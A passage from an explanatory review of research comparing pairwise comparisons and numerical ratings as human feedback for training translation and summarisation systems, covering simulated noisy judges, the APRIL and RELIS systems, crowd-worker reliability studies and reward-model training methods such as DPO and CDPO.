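| Handwriting (error, lower is better) | 14.4 million | 9.3 million | 0.261 | 0.332 |
| Noun phrases (F1, higher is better) | 7.5 million | 4.7 million | 0.923 | 0.914 |
| Translation, fixed list (BLEU, higher is better) | 3.8 million | 1.2 million | 0.2689 | 0.2745 |
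| Translation, fresh search (BLEU, higher is better) | 370,000 | 115,000 | 0.2667 | 0.2733 |

Performance peaked sooner with comparisons than with scores on every task, but at a worse level on the three tasks other than translation. An early peak can mean that a method learns fast or that it stops improving early. The second looks more likely for the news categories, where comparisons left almost three times as many errors as scores. Each comparison requires judging two outputs. Counting both, comparisons needed 230,000 translations in the last row and scores needed 370,000, but comparisons needed more outputs than scores for handwriting and noun phrases.

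Sokolov and colleagues attribute the pairwise method's faster convergence to its less noisy updates. With the same step size for both methods on the translation task, the pairwise updates had about an eighth of the variance of the score-based ones. Part of this gap probably arises because the score-based method had no baseline, which would have reduced its noise. Tuning also contributed to the main result, since the pairwise method used a step size ten times larger in the fresh-search experiment.

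Sokolov and colleagues treated the choice between yes-or-no and graded verdicts as a setting to tune. For noun phrases they used graded verdicts, which record how much better the winner is, so that result does not come from plain comparisons. At a common step size, the graded verdicts had about three times the variance of the scores, yet the method still needed fewer rounds, so variance cannot be the full explanation.

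### Coarse, noisy and skewed ratings

A rating from a person is a less exact signal than a BLEU score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) measured how much this matters by damaging simulated ratings in three ways. They first trained two neural systems, one German-to-English and one Chinese-to-English, on ordinary translations of TED talks. Each system then produced a single translation for each of about 165,000 sentences, received a rating for it, and updated its policy by reinforcement learning, with a value model as the baseline and no reward model. With undamaged ratings, the average BLEU of the sampled translations rose by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese, on a 100-point scale.

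Rounding the ratings to six levels did not hurt performance. With only two levels, good and bad, both systems still improved by at least a point, so the fact that a five-star scale is coarse is a weak argument against using ratings.

Noise did more harm. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their noise to crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations, each scored out of 100 by several workers. The workers agreed about very good and very bad translations but not about middling ones, and a translation with an average of 50 could easily receive scores from 20 to 80. Noise with a fifth of this variance made no difference, but noise with the full variance cut the improvement by about 30 per cent.

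The experiments simulated harsh and lenient raters by raising each score to a power. Most settings preserved at least 90 per cent of the improvement. The exception was the fourth power, with which the Chinese system lost 35 per cent of its improvement. The fourth power turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, so all but the best translations give the system almost nothing to learn from.

The experiment's design favours the ratings in two ways. The errors were independent, so they largely averaged out across 165,000 ratings. Each run also applied the same skew to every rating, which changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. Mixing harsh and lenient raters would change the order too, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test comparisons with matching noise, so it shows that scalar training can tolerate poor ratings, but not that it does so better than pairwise training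 would.

### How APRIL chooses its questions

A company can collect a hundred thousand judgements for one translation system that serves everybody, but no reader will answer that many questions to get a summary of some news articles. APRIL, short for active preference-based reinforcement learning, is a system that Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt built for this situation. Their 2019 article, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, gives the example of the fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy, which belongs in a summary of the assassination but matters less in one of Kennedy's childhood. APRIL builds a summary of up to 100 words by picking sentences from a cluster of articles, and it trains a separate policy for each cluster. The policy should maximise

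sum over summaries y of π(y) × σ(y)

where σ(y) is the number of other possible summaries that the user likes less than y. Divided by the total number of summaries, σ(y) is a win-rate reward for a judge who never errs. The lost spacing between scores does little damage here, because APRIL has no KL penalty and the best policy always produces the top-ranked summary.

The user cannot rank every possible summary, so APRIL estimates the ranking from a few comparisons. It describes each summary by 200 features that record which word pairs it contains, and fits a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(y). Ten answers cannot determine 200 weights, so it mixes the fitted score with a prior:

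estimated score = (1 − c) × h(y) + c × w·φ(y)

The heuristic h, from earlier work on summarisation, rewards a summary for covering the source articles without repeating itself. It needs neither a reference summary nor a user. In the 2019 experiments, c was 0.5.

The questions come from a pool of 5,000 random summaries that the system prepares in advance. Each question pairs the summary y′ that the user has just read with a new one, so ten questions require reading 11 summaries instead of 20. The new summary is the y with the highest value of

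w_g × |estimated score gap between y and y′| + w_d × dissimilarity(y, y′) + w_e × density(y) + w_u × uncertainty(y)

Dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors. Density is high for a summary with a close neighbour in the pool, which steers the questions away from unusual summaries. Uncertainty is high when the model's estimated probability that y is the best summary is near one half. The team tried 56 sets of weights. The best set gave no weight to the score gap and 0.6 to dissimilarity, but dissimilarity alone did almost as well, so they used only that and showed the summary least like the previous one.

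Reinforcement learning starts once the user has finished. The policy builds a summary one sentence at a time and receives a reward only when it stops. The reward is the summary's estimated rank. Training for 3,000 episodes took about 30 seconds with a linear value function and two minutes with a neural one.

### The study of 12 readers

A simulated user needs a realistic rule for making mistakes. To find one, the Darmstadt team asked 12 fluent English speakers at their university to compare ten pairs of summaries each, after reading background on the two news topics. The team measured quality on a scale from 0 to 10, combining three ROUGE scores:

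quality = (10/3) × (ROUGE-1/0.47 + ROUGE-2/0.22 + ROUGE-SU4/0.18)

ROUGE-SU4 also counts word pairs with a few words between them. The three divisors are roughly the best values that any extracted summary can reach. Of the ten pairs, four differed by about 1 point on this scale, three by 3, two by 5 and one by 7.

Participants took 43 seconds on average to compare two summaries and 102 seconds to mark the important word pairs in a single summary, an alternative form of feedback. For ease of use, they gave comparisons 3.8 out of 5 and marking word pairs 2.4. Participants did not rate individual summaries, so the study does not show that comparing is easier than rating.

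The readers made more errors as the quality gap narrowed. In one pair with a gap of about 1, only 7 of the 12 chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score, whereas all 12 did so in a pair with a gap of about 5. The team fitted the answers with

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/m))

and found m = 2.14. The fitted chance of picking the better summary is 61 per cent for a gap of 1, 80 per cent for 3, 91 per cent for 5 and 96 per cent for 7.

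This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each hidden score equal to the quality divided by 2.14. The whole quality scale then covers 4.7 points of hidden score, and a perfect summary beats a worthless one 99 per cent of the time. This simulated reader is far more believable than the one who compares translations by raw BLEU and prefers a perfect translation to a worthless one only 73 per cent of the time. However, the estimate is based on 120 answers about two topics. It also counts every disagreement with ROUGE as an error, so it cannot distinguish a careless reader from one who wanted different information than the reference's author did.

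### Noise and the value of a good question

Choosing questions is difficult because separating the best summary from good ones requires comparing close pairs, and each answer about a close pair gives little information. Under the fitted curve, if two summaries are 5 points apart, one answer gives about 0.57 bits of information on which is better. If they are 1 point apart, it gives about 0.04 bits, so the closer pair needs about 15 times as many answers.

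The team partly blamed the slow progress of pairwise structured prediction, the direct method described earlier, on its tendency to select pairs that differ widely in quality. Their own preferred rule also does this to some extent, because dissimilar summaries are more likely to differ in quality, yet they credit part of its success to this tendency.

How much a clever rule helps depends on the judge. The first version of the system, in *APRIL*, used five simulated judges. One never made a mistake. Two answered at random 10 and 30 per cent of the time, so they were wrong in 5 and 15 per cent of their answers. The other two followed the logistic curve, with values of m that correspond to 1.0 and 3.3 on the later 0-to-10 scale, one below and one above the human estimate. The table shows the correlation between the ranking learned from 100 questions and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.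 The heuristic alone scored 0.30.

| Simulated judge | Random questions | Direct method's questions | Questions about uncertain summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Wrong 15% of the time | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Logistic, m = 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Logistic, m = 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With an accurate judge, asking about uncertain summaries improved on the heuristic by roughly four times as much as asking random questions did. With the noisiest judge, a hundred questions of any kind barely improved the ranking. This helps explain why the 2019 version did best with dissimilar pairs, since its simulated user was noisier than the logistic judge with m = 1.0.

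### APRIL against the direct method

Both papers compare APRIL with pairwise structured prediction on three standard collections from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation evaluations. The direct method also starts from the heuristic, then updates its policy once after each answer. The table shows the 2019 ROUGE-1 scores, with the simulated reader's m set to 2.14 and APRIL using the neural value function. The last row shows the result of the same reinforcement learning applied to the true quality scores.

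| Questions | DUC'01, direct | DUC'01, APRIL | DUC'02, direct | DUC'02, APRIL | DUC'04, direct | DUC'04, APRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.372 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.339 | 0.349 | 0.361 | 0.373 | 0.388 |
| 50 | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.351 | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.396 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.357 | 0.351 | 0.374 | 0.381 | 0.407 |
| True scores | – | 0.452 | – | 0.483 | – | 0.492 |

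The direct method's scores hardly changed, which is unsurprising because it took 115,000 comparisons to adapt a translation system. APRIL improved with ten questions on all three collections, but the gains were small in absolute terms. On DUC'01, its summaries included about one and a half more of every hundred words in the reference after ten answers, and about three more after a hundred. A hundred answers closed only 18 to 29 per cent of the gap to training on the true scores.

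The size of APRIL's lead depends on the judge's errors, as the 2018 results on DUC'01 show.

| Simulated judge | Direct, 10 questions | APRIL, 10 questions | Direct, 100 questions | APRIL, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.332 | 0.357 | 0.353 | 0.363 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.350 | 0.353 |
| Wrong 15% of the time | 0.320 | 0.339 | 0.345 | 0.349 |
| Logistic, m = 1.0 | 0.319 | 0.347 | 0.321 | 0.350 |
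| Logistic, m = 3.3 | 0.314 | 0.337 | 0.320 | 0.347 |

When the judge was always right, the direct method nearly caught up after 100 questions, coming within 0.002 on DUC'02. When the judge made logistic errors, the method did not improve. This may be because logistic errors cluster on pairs of similar quality, or simply because there are many of them. Random extracts tend to be similar in quality, so a logistic judge may be wrong far more than 15 per cent of the time, and the experiment did not hold the overall error rate constant.

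### Tests with real users

In the 2018 tests, people judged the finished summaries, but a perfect simulated judge had answered the questions. All seven participants preferred APRIL's summary to the direct method's on all three topics. In the 2019 tests, seven users each answered ten questions on three clusters of articles, then compared the resulting summary with the one APRIL would have produced without their answers. They chose the interactive summary in 15 of 21 cases. Random choices would favour it at least that often about 4 per cent of the time, and the 21 choices came from only seven people, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

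On one cluster, four of the seven preferred the interactive summary, although its average quality by the ROUGE formula was lower. The same formula supplied the answers in every simulation, so the simulated answers can be the opposite of what people prefer.

The seven users also compared six of APRIL's summaries with six from the direct method. On a cluster about a short single event, the removal of Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin, they were evenly split and gave the two methods similar ratings. On the other two clusters they preferred APRIL's summaries 82 and 75 per cent of the time and rated them about one and a half points higher on a five-point scale. That is a larger difference than one would expect from the ROUGE scores. However, the seven had answered APRIL's questions themselves, while two other people had answered the direct method's, so some participants may have been judging a summary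 tailored to their own preferences.

The team also took these tests as confirmation of their noise model, because the simulated reader's preferences correlated with the real ones at 0.95 and 0.97. Each correlation is calculated from three points, one for each cluster, and neither is statistically significant.

### Where APRIL's lead comes from

APRIL differs from the direct method in at least four ways: it learns a reward, chooses its questions differently, keeps the heuristic as a prior, and reuses each answer throughout 3,000 episodes of training. The main comparison changes all of these at once, but some of the smaller experiments separate them.

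The choice of questions seems to account for little of the lead. In the 2019 article, the team gave APRIL's ranking model the questions chosen by the direct method. After 50 answers from the noisy simulated reader, the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.19, for the heuristic alone, to 0.28. With dissimilar pairs it rose to 0.30, so the direct method's questions produced about four fifths of that gain. Random questions did worse than either, at about 0.24.

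The prior matters much more when answers are scarce. In the 2018 experiments, the team also ranked summaries by the fitted Bradley-Terry scores alone, without the heuristic. With ten questions, no way of choosing them made these rankings better than the heuristic's own. The direct method starts from the heuristic, but nothing keeps it close to the heuristic afterward. In the noisier 2018 settings, ten answers often failed to improve it or made it worse.

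Reusing the answers also helps. With the reward held fixed, APRIL's summaries improved as the number of training episodes increased. But a learner can also reuse answers without a reward model, by storing the comparisons and updating the policy on them many times, as DPO does. DPO's reference policy also acts as a kind of prior. Neither paper includes such a learner, so APRIL's lead over a method that discards each answer after one use is weak evidence of how APRIL would compare with DPO. The nearest evidence is Shi and colleagues' 2025 test on GPT-2, in which both methods could reuse the data and the reward model still outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

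### Rewards learned from other documents

APRIL starts over with each cluster of articles. *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) instead introduced RELIS, which learns one reward function from many clusters. RELIS uses that function to train a policy for each new cluster, without asking any questions about the new articles.

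RELIS provides a more controlled test of ratings against comparisons than the other experiments here. For each training cluster, Gao and colleagues sampled 3,000 summaries and ranked them by ROUGE. They then fitted the reward either to the ranks, by squared error as with ratings, or to comparisons between pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss or one of two alternatives. The features and the linear form of the reward stayed the same. With a simulated judge that made no errors and plentiful feedback (100,000 pairs for the comparisons), the choice of loss made no significant difference, though Bradley-Terry was consistently slightly ahead. Ten times as many pairs did not help, while a tenth as many made the ranking significantly worse.

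The quality of the reward mattered more. REAPER, an older system, uses the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with a handmade reward. Replacing that reward with the learned one raised ROUGE-1 from 0.324 to 0.347 on DUC'01, with similar gains on the other two collections. With a comparable linear value function, APRIL needed about 100 questions on each cluster to reach the same level. However, the simulated user in these experiments always prefers the reference summary, and a reward function can learn this kind of general preference from other people's documents. A reader with unusual interests would gain less from RELIS and more from answering questions. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two by using a general reward as the starting point for a few personal questions.

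Gao and colleagues also trained a single policy across clusters, using the true ROUGE-based scores as its reward. It reached only 0.287 on DUC'01, well below RELIS, and took 1,560 seconds of training per cluster, against 2 seconds for the RELIS reward. They attribute the low score to the collections containing far fewer examples than a policy needs to learn to summarise any cluster. This fits the theoretical argument that a reward can be simpler to learn than a policy. However, the two systems represented summaries with different features, so the experiment does not isolate that cause. RELIS is also slower when it summarises, because it spends 34 seconds training a new policy for each cluster, while the shared policy needs only 4 seconds.

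Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for this two-stage design. If the learned ranking misplaces no summary by more than ε positions, and reinforcement learning comes within δ positions of the best average rank, the final policy's average true rank is within ε + δ positions of the top. The errors of the two stages therefore add rather than multiply. But ε is the worst error over all summaries, and the learned rankings correlated with the true ones at only about 0.6, so ε could be very large.

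A later experiment with few questions shows that old data can also do harm. In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022) trained a neural summariser using a pretrained reward model and PPO. Their simulated judge preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score but answered at random 10 per cent of the time. During training on new documents, they mixed in documents from the summariser's earlier training. Adding randomly chosen old documents gave worse results than adding none. Adding those most similar to the new documents raised ROUGE-1 (out of 100) from 26.0 to 28.6 on a collection of Reddit posts after 64 interactions. With feedback on only four new documents, training on those alone failed to improve the summariser and eventually made it worse. Adding similar old documents, or ones whose summaries had scored poorly with the reward model, improved it.

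## Studies of how reliably people compare and rate texts

Real judges make mistakes that experimenters do not build into simulated ones. Developers often ask people to compare texts rather than rate them because they believe comparing is easier and more reliable. Researchers tend to cite the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 work for this belief, but few have tested it on text. APRIL's study of 12 readers did not test it, because the readers did not rate any summaries.

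### Seven tasks for crowd workers

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers. About half gave numerical answers, such as the share of a box that a circle filled or the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph. The rest saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value.

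Ratings in principle carry more information than comparisons, because two ratings can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher. Shah and colleagues did this with the numerical answers and counted how often the result was wrong. The converted ratings were less accurate than direct comparisons in all seven tasks. They would have been equally accurate if people compared two things by rating each and taking the difference. An extended version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives different figures for six of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of errors in both versions. Image relevance and taglines have no right answer, so for them an error means a disagreement between workers.

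| Task | Comparisons, 2014 | Converted ratings, 2014 | Comparisons, 2015 | Converted ratings, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 | 20 | 29 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22 | 27 | 31 | 35 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 | 17 | 20 |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40 | 46 | 40 | 42 |
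| Quality of product taglines | 29 | 31 | 44 | 42 |

In the later figures, comparing helps most with circles and piano notes and least with the two tasks that involve reading. For taglines, the task most like judging a generator's output, rating works slightly better. The two-point difference means little with about 50 workers in each group, but these experiments are still only weak evidence that people judge text better by comparing.

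Workers also finished the comparison version of every task sooner. According to the later figures, the whole task took 44 to 73 per cent as long as the rating version. If each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison version required half as many answers, and each comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a rating.

### How much less noisy a comparison must be

A comparison gives at most one bit, so it has to be more accurate than a rating to be worth as much. Shah and colleagues worked out how much more under Thurstone's model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a bell curve where Bradley-Terry uses a logistic one. Each of d items has a hidden score between −B and B. A rating is the score plus random noise with standard deviation σ_r. A comparison adds noise with standard deviation σ_c to the difference between two scores and records only which side of zero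 the result falls on. With n judgements spread evenly, and n large, the mean squared error of the estimated scores is

- d × σ_r² / n for ratings
- between 0.0008 × κ × d × σ_c² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σ_c² / n for comparisons

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_c) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_c)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so κ is at most 0.25.

Both errors change with d/n in the same way, so which method has the smaller error depends on the noise and the range of scores, not on the number of items or judgements. But the limits are too far apart to show which method is better in most real cases. Even with κ at 0.25, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are more accurate only if ratings are about nine times as noisy as comparisons. If σ_c equals B, ratings must be about 100 times as noisy.

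When the items are close in quality, the same model gives a sharper threshold. The error from comparisons is then about 0.79 × d × σ_c² / n, so comparisons are more accurate than ratings if σ_c is below 1.13 × σ_r. Subtracting one independent rating from another gives noise of 1.41 × σ_r, so comparing has to remove about a fifth of that noise. If a comparison takes as long as two ratings, the threshold drops to 0.80 × σ_r and comparing has to remove 44 per cent. It has to remove even more when items differ widely in quality, because large gaps take many more comparisons to measure.

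For the three tasks with suitable data, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the scores from their answers. The squared error for distances was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with ratings, and for piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51. For spelling, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, ratings did negligibly better, with an error of 0.35 against 0.36 for comparisons. Comparisons gave a better ordering in all three tasks. They advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers before choosing between the methods, which is harder for most writing because it has no answer key.

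More recent simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) recovered hidden scores almost equally well from comparisons, ratings or a mixture of both on the same budget, though comparisons alone did slightly better. The paper also constructs a setting in which the mixture does best.

### Thirty students and 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the belief directly on text. They translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, one general and one adapted to such talks, and kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, and 14 others compared them in pairs. The first group saw 200 translations twice and the second saw 100 pairs twice, so that the researchers could check whether each person judged consistently.

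The table gives the results as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judgements | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised for each person | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Standardised ratings, 8 most consistent people | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Standardised ratings, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
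| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent people | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Comparisons, most disputed pairs removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People agreed with one another about equally poorly when comparing texts and when rating them. Standardising the ratings improved agreement significantly. Comparisons can't be corrected in the same way, because a person's choice between two texts doesn't show how high or low that person tends to rate.

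Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, later cited 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that people rate translations more reliably than they compare them. The original data do not support so firm a conclusion. The original researchers removed inconsistent people using a separate cut-off for each task, which kept half of the people who rated but only 5 of the 14 who compared. Removing disputed items instead makes comparisons slightly more reliable than ratings.

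Self-consistency was higher for comparisons (0.51) than for ratings (0.40), but with so few people a gap of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The students also found comparing a little easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who rated had trouble weighing one kind of error against another, and those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad.

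### From the students' labels to better translations

Kreutzer and colleagues next tested the two reward models on 1,314 new translations. They measured quality by how few edits would turn a translation into the human reference. The rank correlation between a model's scores and this measure was 0.22 for the model trained on the ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on the comparisons.

The students' inconsistency probably did not cause this gap. When the labels were computed from BLEU without error, the correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, so comparisons did no better. One likely reason is that 800 translations give 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The simulated preferences were also very weak, because they came from putting raw BLEU scores into the Bradley-Terry model.

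The last step was to train the translation system itself.

| Training signal | BLEU on new talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| Students' ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to students' comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to students' ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model fitted to simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated scores | 32.5 |

Fitting a reward model to the ratings produced about twice the gain of using the same ratings directly, which suggests that the extra step is worthwhile when labels are scarce. The experiment did not include a comparable test of direct preference training, so it is unclear whether DPO would have made good use of 400 pairs.

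Models trained on ratings scored 0.3 BLEU higher than models trained on comparisons, a small but statistically significant difference. Scores varied by about 0.1 or less across repeated training runs. But every run used labels from the same 30 students, so this variation does not show how much the result would change with another group. The study is good evidence that comparisons are not always the better choice, but it is much weaker evidence that ratings are better in general.

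### Why 148,000 star ratings failed

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 ratings that eBay shoppers had given, on a five-star scale, to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. Training on these ratings did not significantly improve translation quality.

To find out why, the team had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to the title of a packet of bean seeds, while the experts gave it 4.7. The shoppers saw a photograph next to each title and may have been rating the product or their purchase. The experts also barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement. Many titles are strings of keywords, so it is hard to say what a good translation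 would be.

A network trained to predict eBay shoppers' star ratings of translated titles reached a correlation of only 0.12 on held-out titles, but 0.88 when trained to predict BLEU scores instead. The network could therefore learn from consistent labels, so the low correlation was due to the ratings. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, noisy ratings still improved translations because the average rating tracked quality. The eBay ratings did not track quality on average, so collecting more of them would not have helped.

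Rewards based on clicks worked better. The team gathered about 164,000 cases in which a shopper had searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title. They then rewarded translations for using the words in the search, which improved both BLEU and performance on the search task. The reward was still a single number, but it came from what shoppers did for their own purposes.

### Fitting the same labels in two ways

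The student experiment changed both the question put to the judges and the formula fitted to their answers. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) changed only the formula. It used an existing set of ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, in which five crowd workers scored each summary on a three-point scale. One group of reward models learned to predict the average rating by minimizing squared error. The other used the Bradley-Terry formula to learn which of two summaries of the same article had the higher average.

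In all six network designs that Böhm and colleagues tried, the model trained on pairwise comparisons ranked new summaries slightly better than the one trained by regression. With the best design, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505 for pairwise training and 0.487 for regression. ROUGE-1 reached only 0.290.

The number of training examples may explain why this seems to contradict the translation result. Five summaries of one article give five ratings and up to ten pairs, while the students' translations gave only half as many pairs as ratings. Pairs also remove differences between articles, which a regression model has to learn even though they don't help it choose among summaries of one article. Böhm and colleagues used only the pairwise version to train summarisers. In a test on 20 articles, people preferred the resulting summaries 75 per cent of the time, and those from the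 same system trained on ROUGE 15 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test whether the regression version would have done as well.

That experiment derived its pairs from ratings rather than from direct comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, collected human comparisons for pairs of chatbot answers that people had already rated. With matched data, the best regression model, trained on the ratings, and the best Bradley-Terry model, trained on the comparisons, scored almost the same on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The best Bradley-Terry model gave more weight to pairs in which annotators had marked a stronger preference. Training on the ratings first and then the comparisons did better than either alone, scoring 94.1 out of 100, so the two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information.

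### Easy comparisons and hard ones

Low agreement can mean that the judges were careless or that the two texts are about equally good. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied how agreement affects a reward model, using a public dataset of almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries collected by OpenAI. The annotators agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. OpenAI's own researchers agreed about 80 per cent of the time on the easiest kind of pair and 65 per cent on the hardest.

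Gooding and Mansoor trained the same reward model on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one covering the whole range and one chosen at random. The model trained on the whole range was best at predicting new verdicts, ahead of the one trained on near-unanimous pairs, and the model trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The random set also did well, as expected, because it contained much the same spread of agreement as the whole-range set.

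Gooding and Mansoor also tested both models on a separate set of summaries that experts had scored for four qualities. The high-agreement model's rank correlation with the expert scores was 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.35 for coherence, while the model trained on the full range of agreement had correlations of 0.35 and 0.54. They suggest that people agree most on obvious differences, and that a model trained on these may learn only superficial signs of quality.

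The Bradley-Terry formula suggests a reason to keep comparisons on which raters disagree. Near-unanimous pairs contain too few dissenting votes to measure how much better one text is, and evenly split pairs do not show which text is better, so a reward model needs both kinds to learn the order of the texts and how far apart they are. A developer who keeps only the comparisons on which everyone agrees gets cleaner labels but may get a worse reward model.

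### Ratings and comparisons that conflict

People may prefer a different text depending on whether they rate texts or compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise comparisons of the same chatbot answers. They turned the ratings into comparisons, counting equal ratings as a tie, and found that these disagreed with the direct comparisons for about 60 per cent of 500 pairs.

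The two methods gave the same result for 41 per cent of the pairs. For 45 per cent, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. They picked opposite winners for the remaining 14 per cent, which is about a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people, because different annotators could have supplied the two labels. Even when all four annotators made comparisons, the fourth matched the majority of the other three only 63 per cent of the time, with partial credit for ties.

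The annotators' explanations suggest that people also focus on different qualities when comparing answers than when rating them. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

Whether people compare or rate texts can affect the result of an experiment on training methods. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. The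 reward model trained on comparisons had nearly twice as many labels, but that cannot explain why the order changed with the form of the test. An experiment that reports only pairwise win rates may therefore favour systems trained on comparisons.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Even a perfectly reliable comparison doesn't show how strongly the judge prefers one text to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed how this can hurt a minority of users. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that it is a problem even when only one person's preferences count, because training a model involves trade-offs between prompts. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two comparisons and the first wins only one.

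One proof about pairwise comparisons uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would give identical comparisons, so any training method would return the same model to both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one text to another. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate that pair's win rate. In practice, training does trade off some comparisons against others. In one DPO run, the average validation loss fell, but the loss for 27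 of 100 validation examples ended higher than it started.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Nobody actually paid. The annotators said that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain comparisons. To correct for differences between annotators, the method divides each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Training then uses the loss

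(βh − w)²

where w is the stated amount and h is, as in IPO, how far training has changed the log-odds between the two answers. If every w were 0.5, this would be the IPO loss multiplied by β². IPO gives every comparison the same target, and this method, which Whitfill and Slocum call CDPO, gives each comparison a target that reflects its importance.

On held-out pairs, CDPO's implicit rewards predicted the stated amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than DPO's. The amounts therefore contain a learnable signal, but the test favours CDPO, which had trained on that quantity and scale. The test also does not measure the quality of the answers.

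Three further experiments come closer to that question.

- In a small setting where annotators could judge whole models, CDPO chose the one they preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases and DPO in 83 per cent.
- With simulated labels that gave the exact difference in reward, CDPO's answers had a 50 per cent higher average reward. After 2,000 training steps it was already ahead of DPO after more than 14,000.
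- With the real amounts, CDPO favoured the preferred answer about as often as DPO, 51.6 against 51.1 per cent. When each pair counted in proportion to the stated amount, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8.

In the last experiment CDPO did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as expected of a method that concentrates on what annotators value most. It also won more often against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, though both win rates were low (5.9 and 3.8 per cent). The gain was much larger with simulated labels, which shows how much strength of preference could help if people reported it exactly. The five annotators' hypothetical payments evidently capture only part of that strength.

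### How label errors reach the policy

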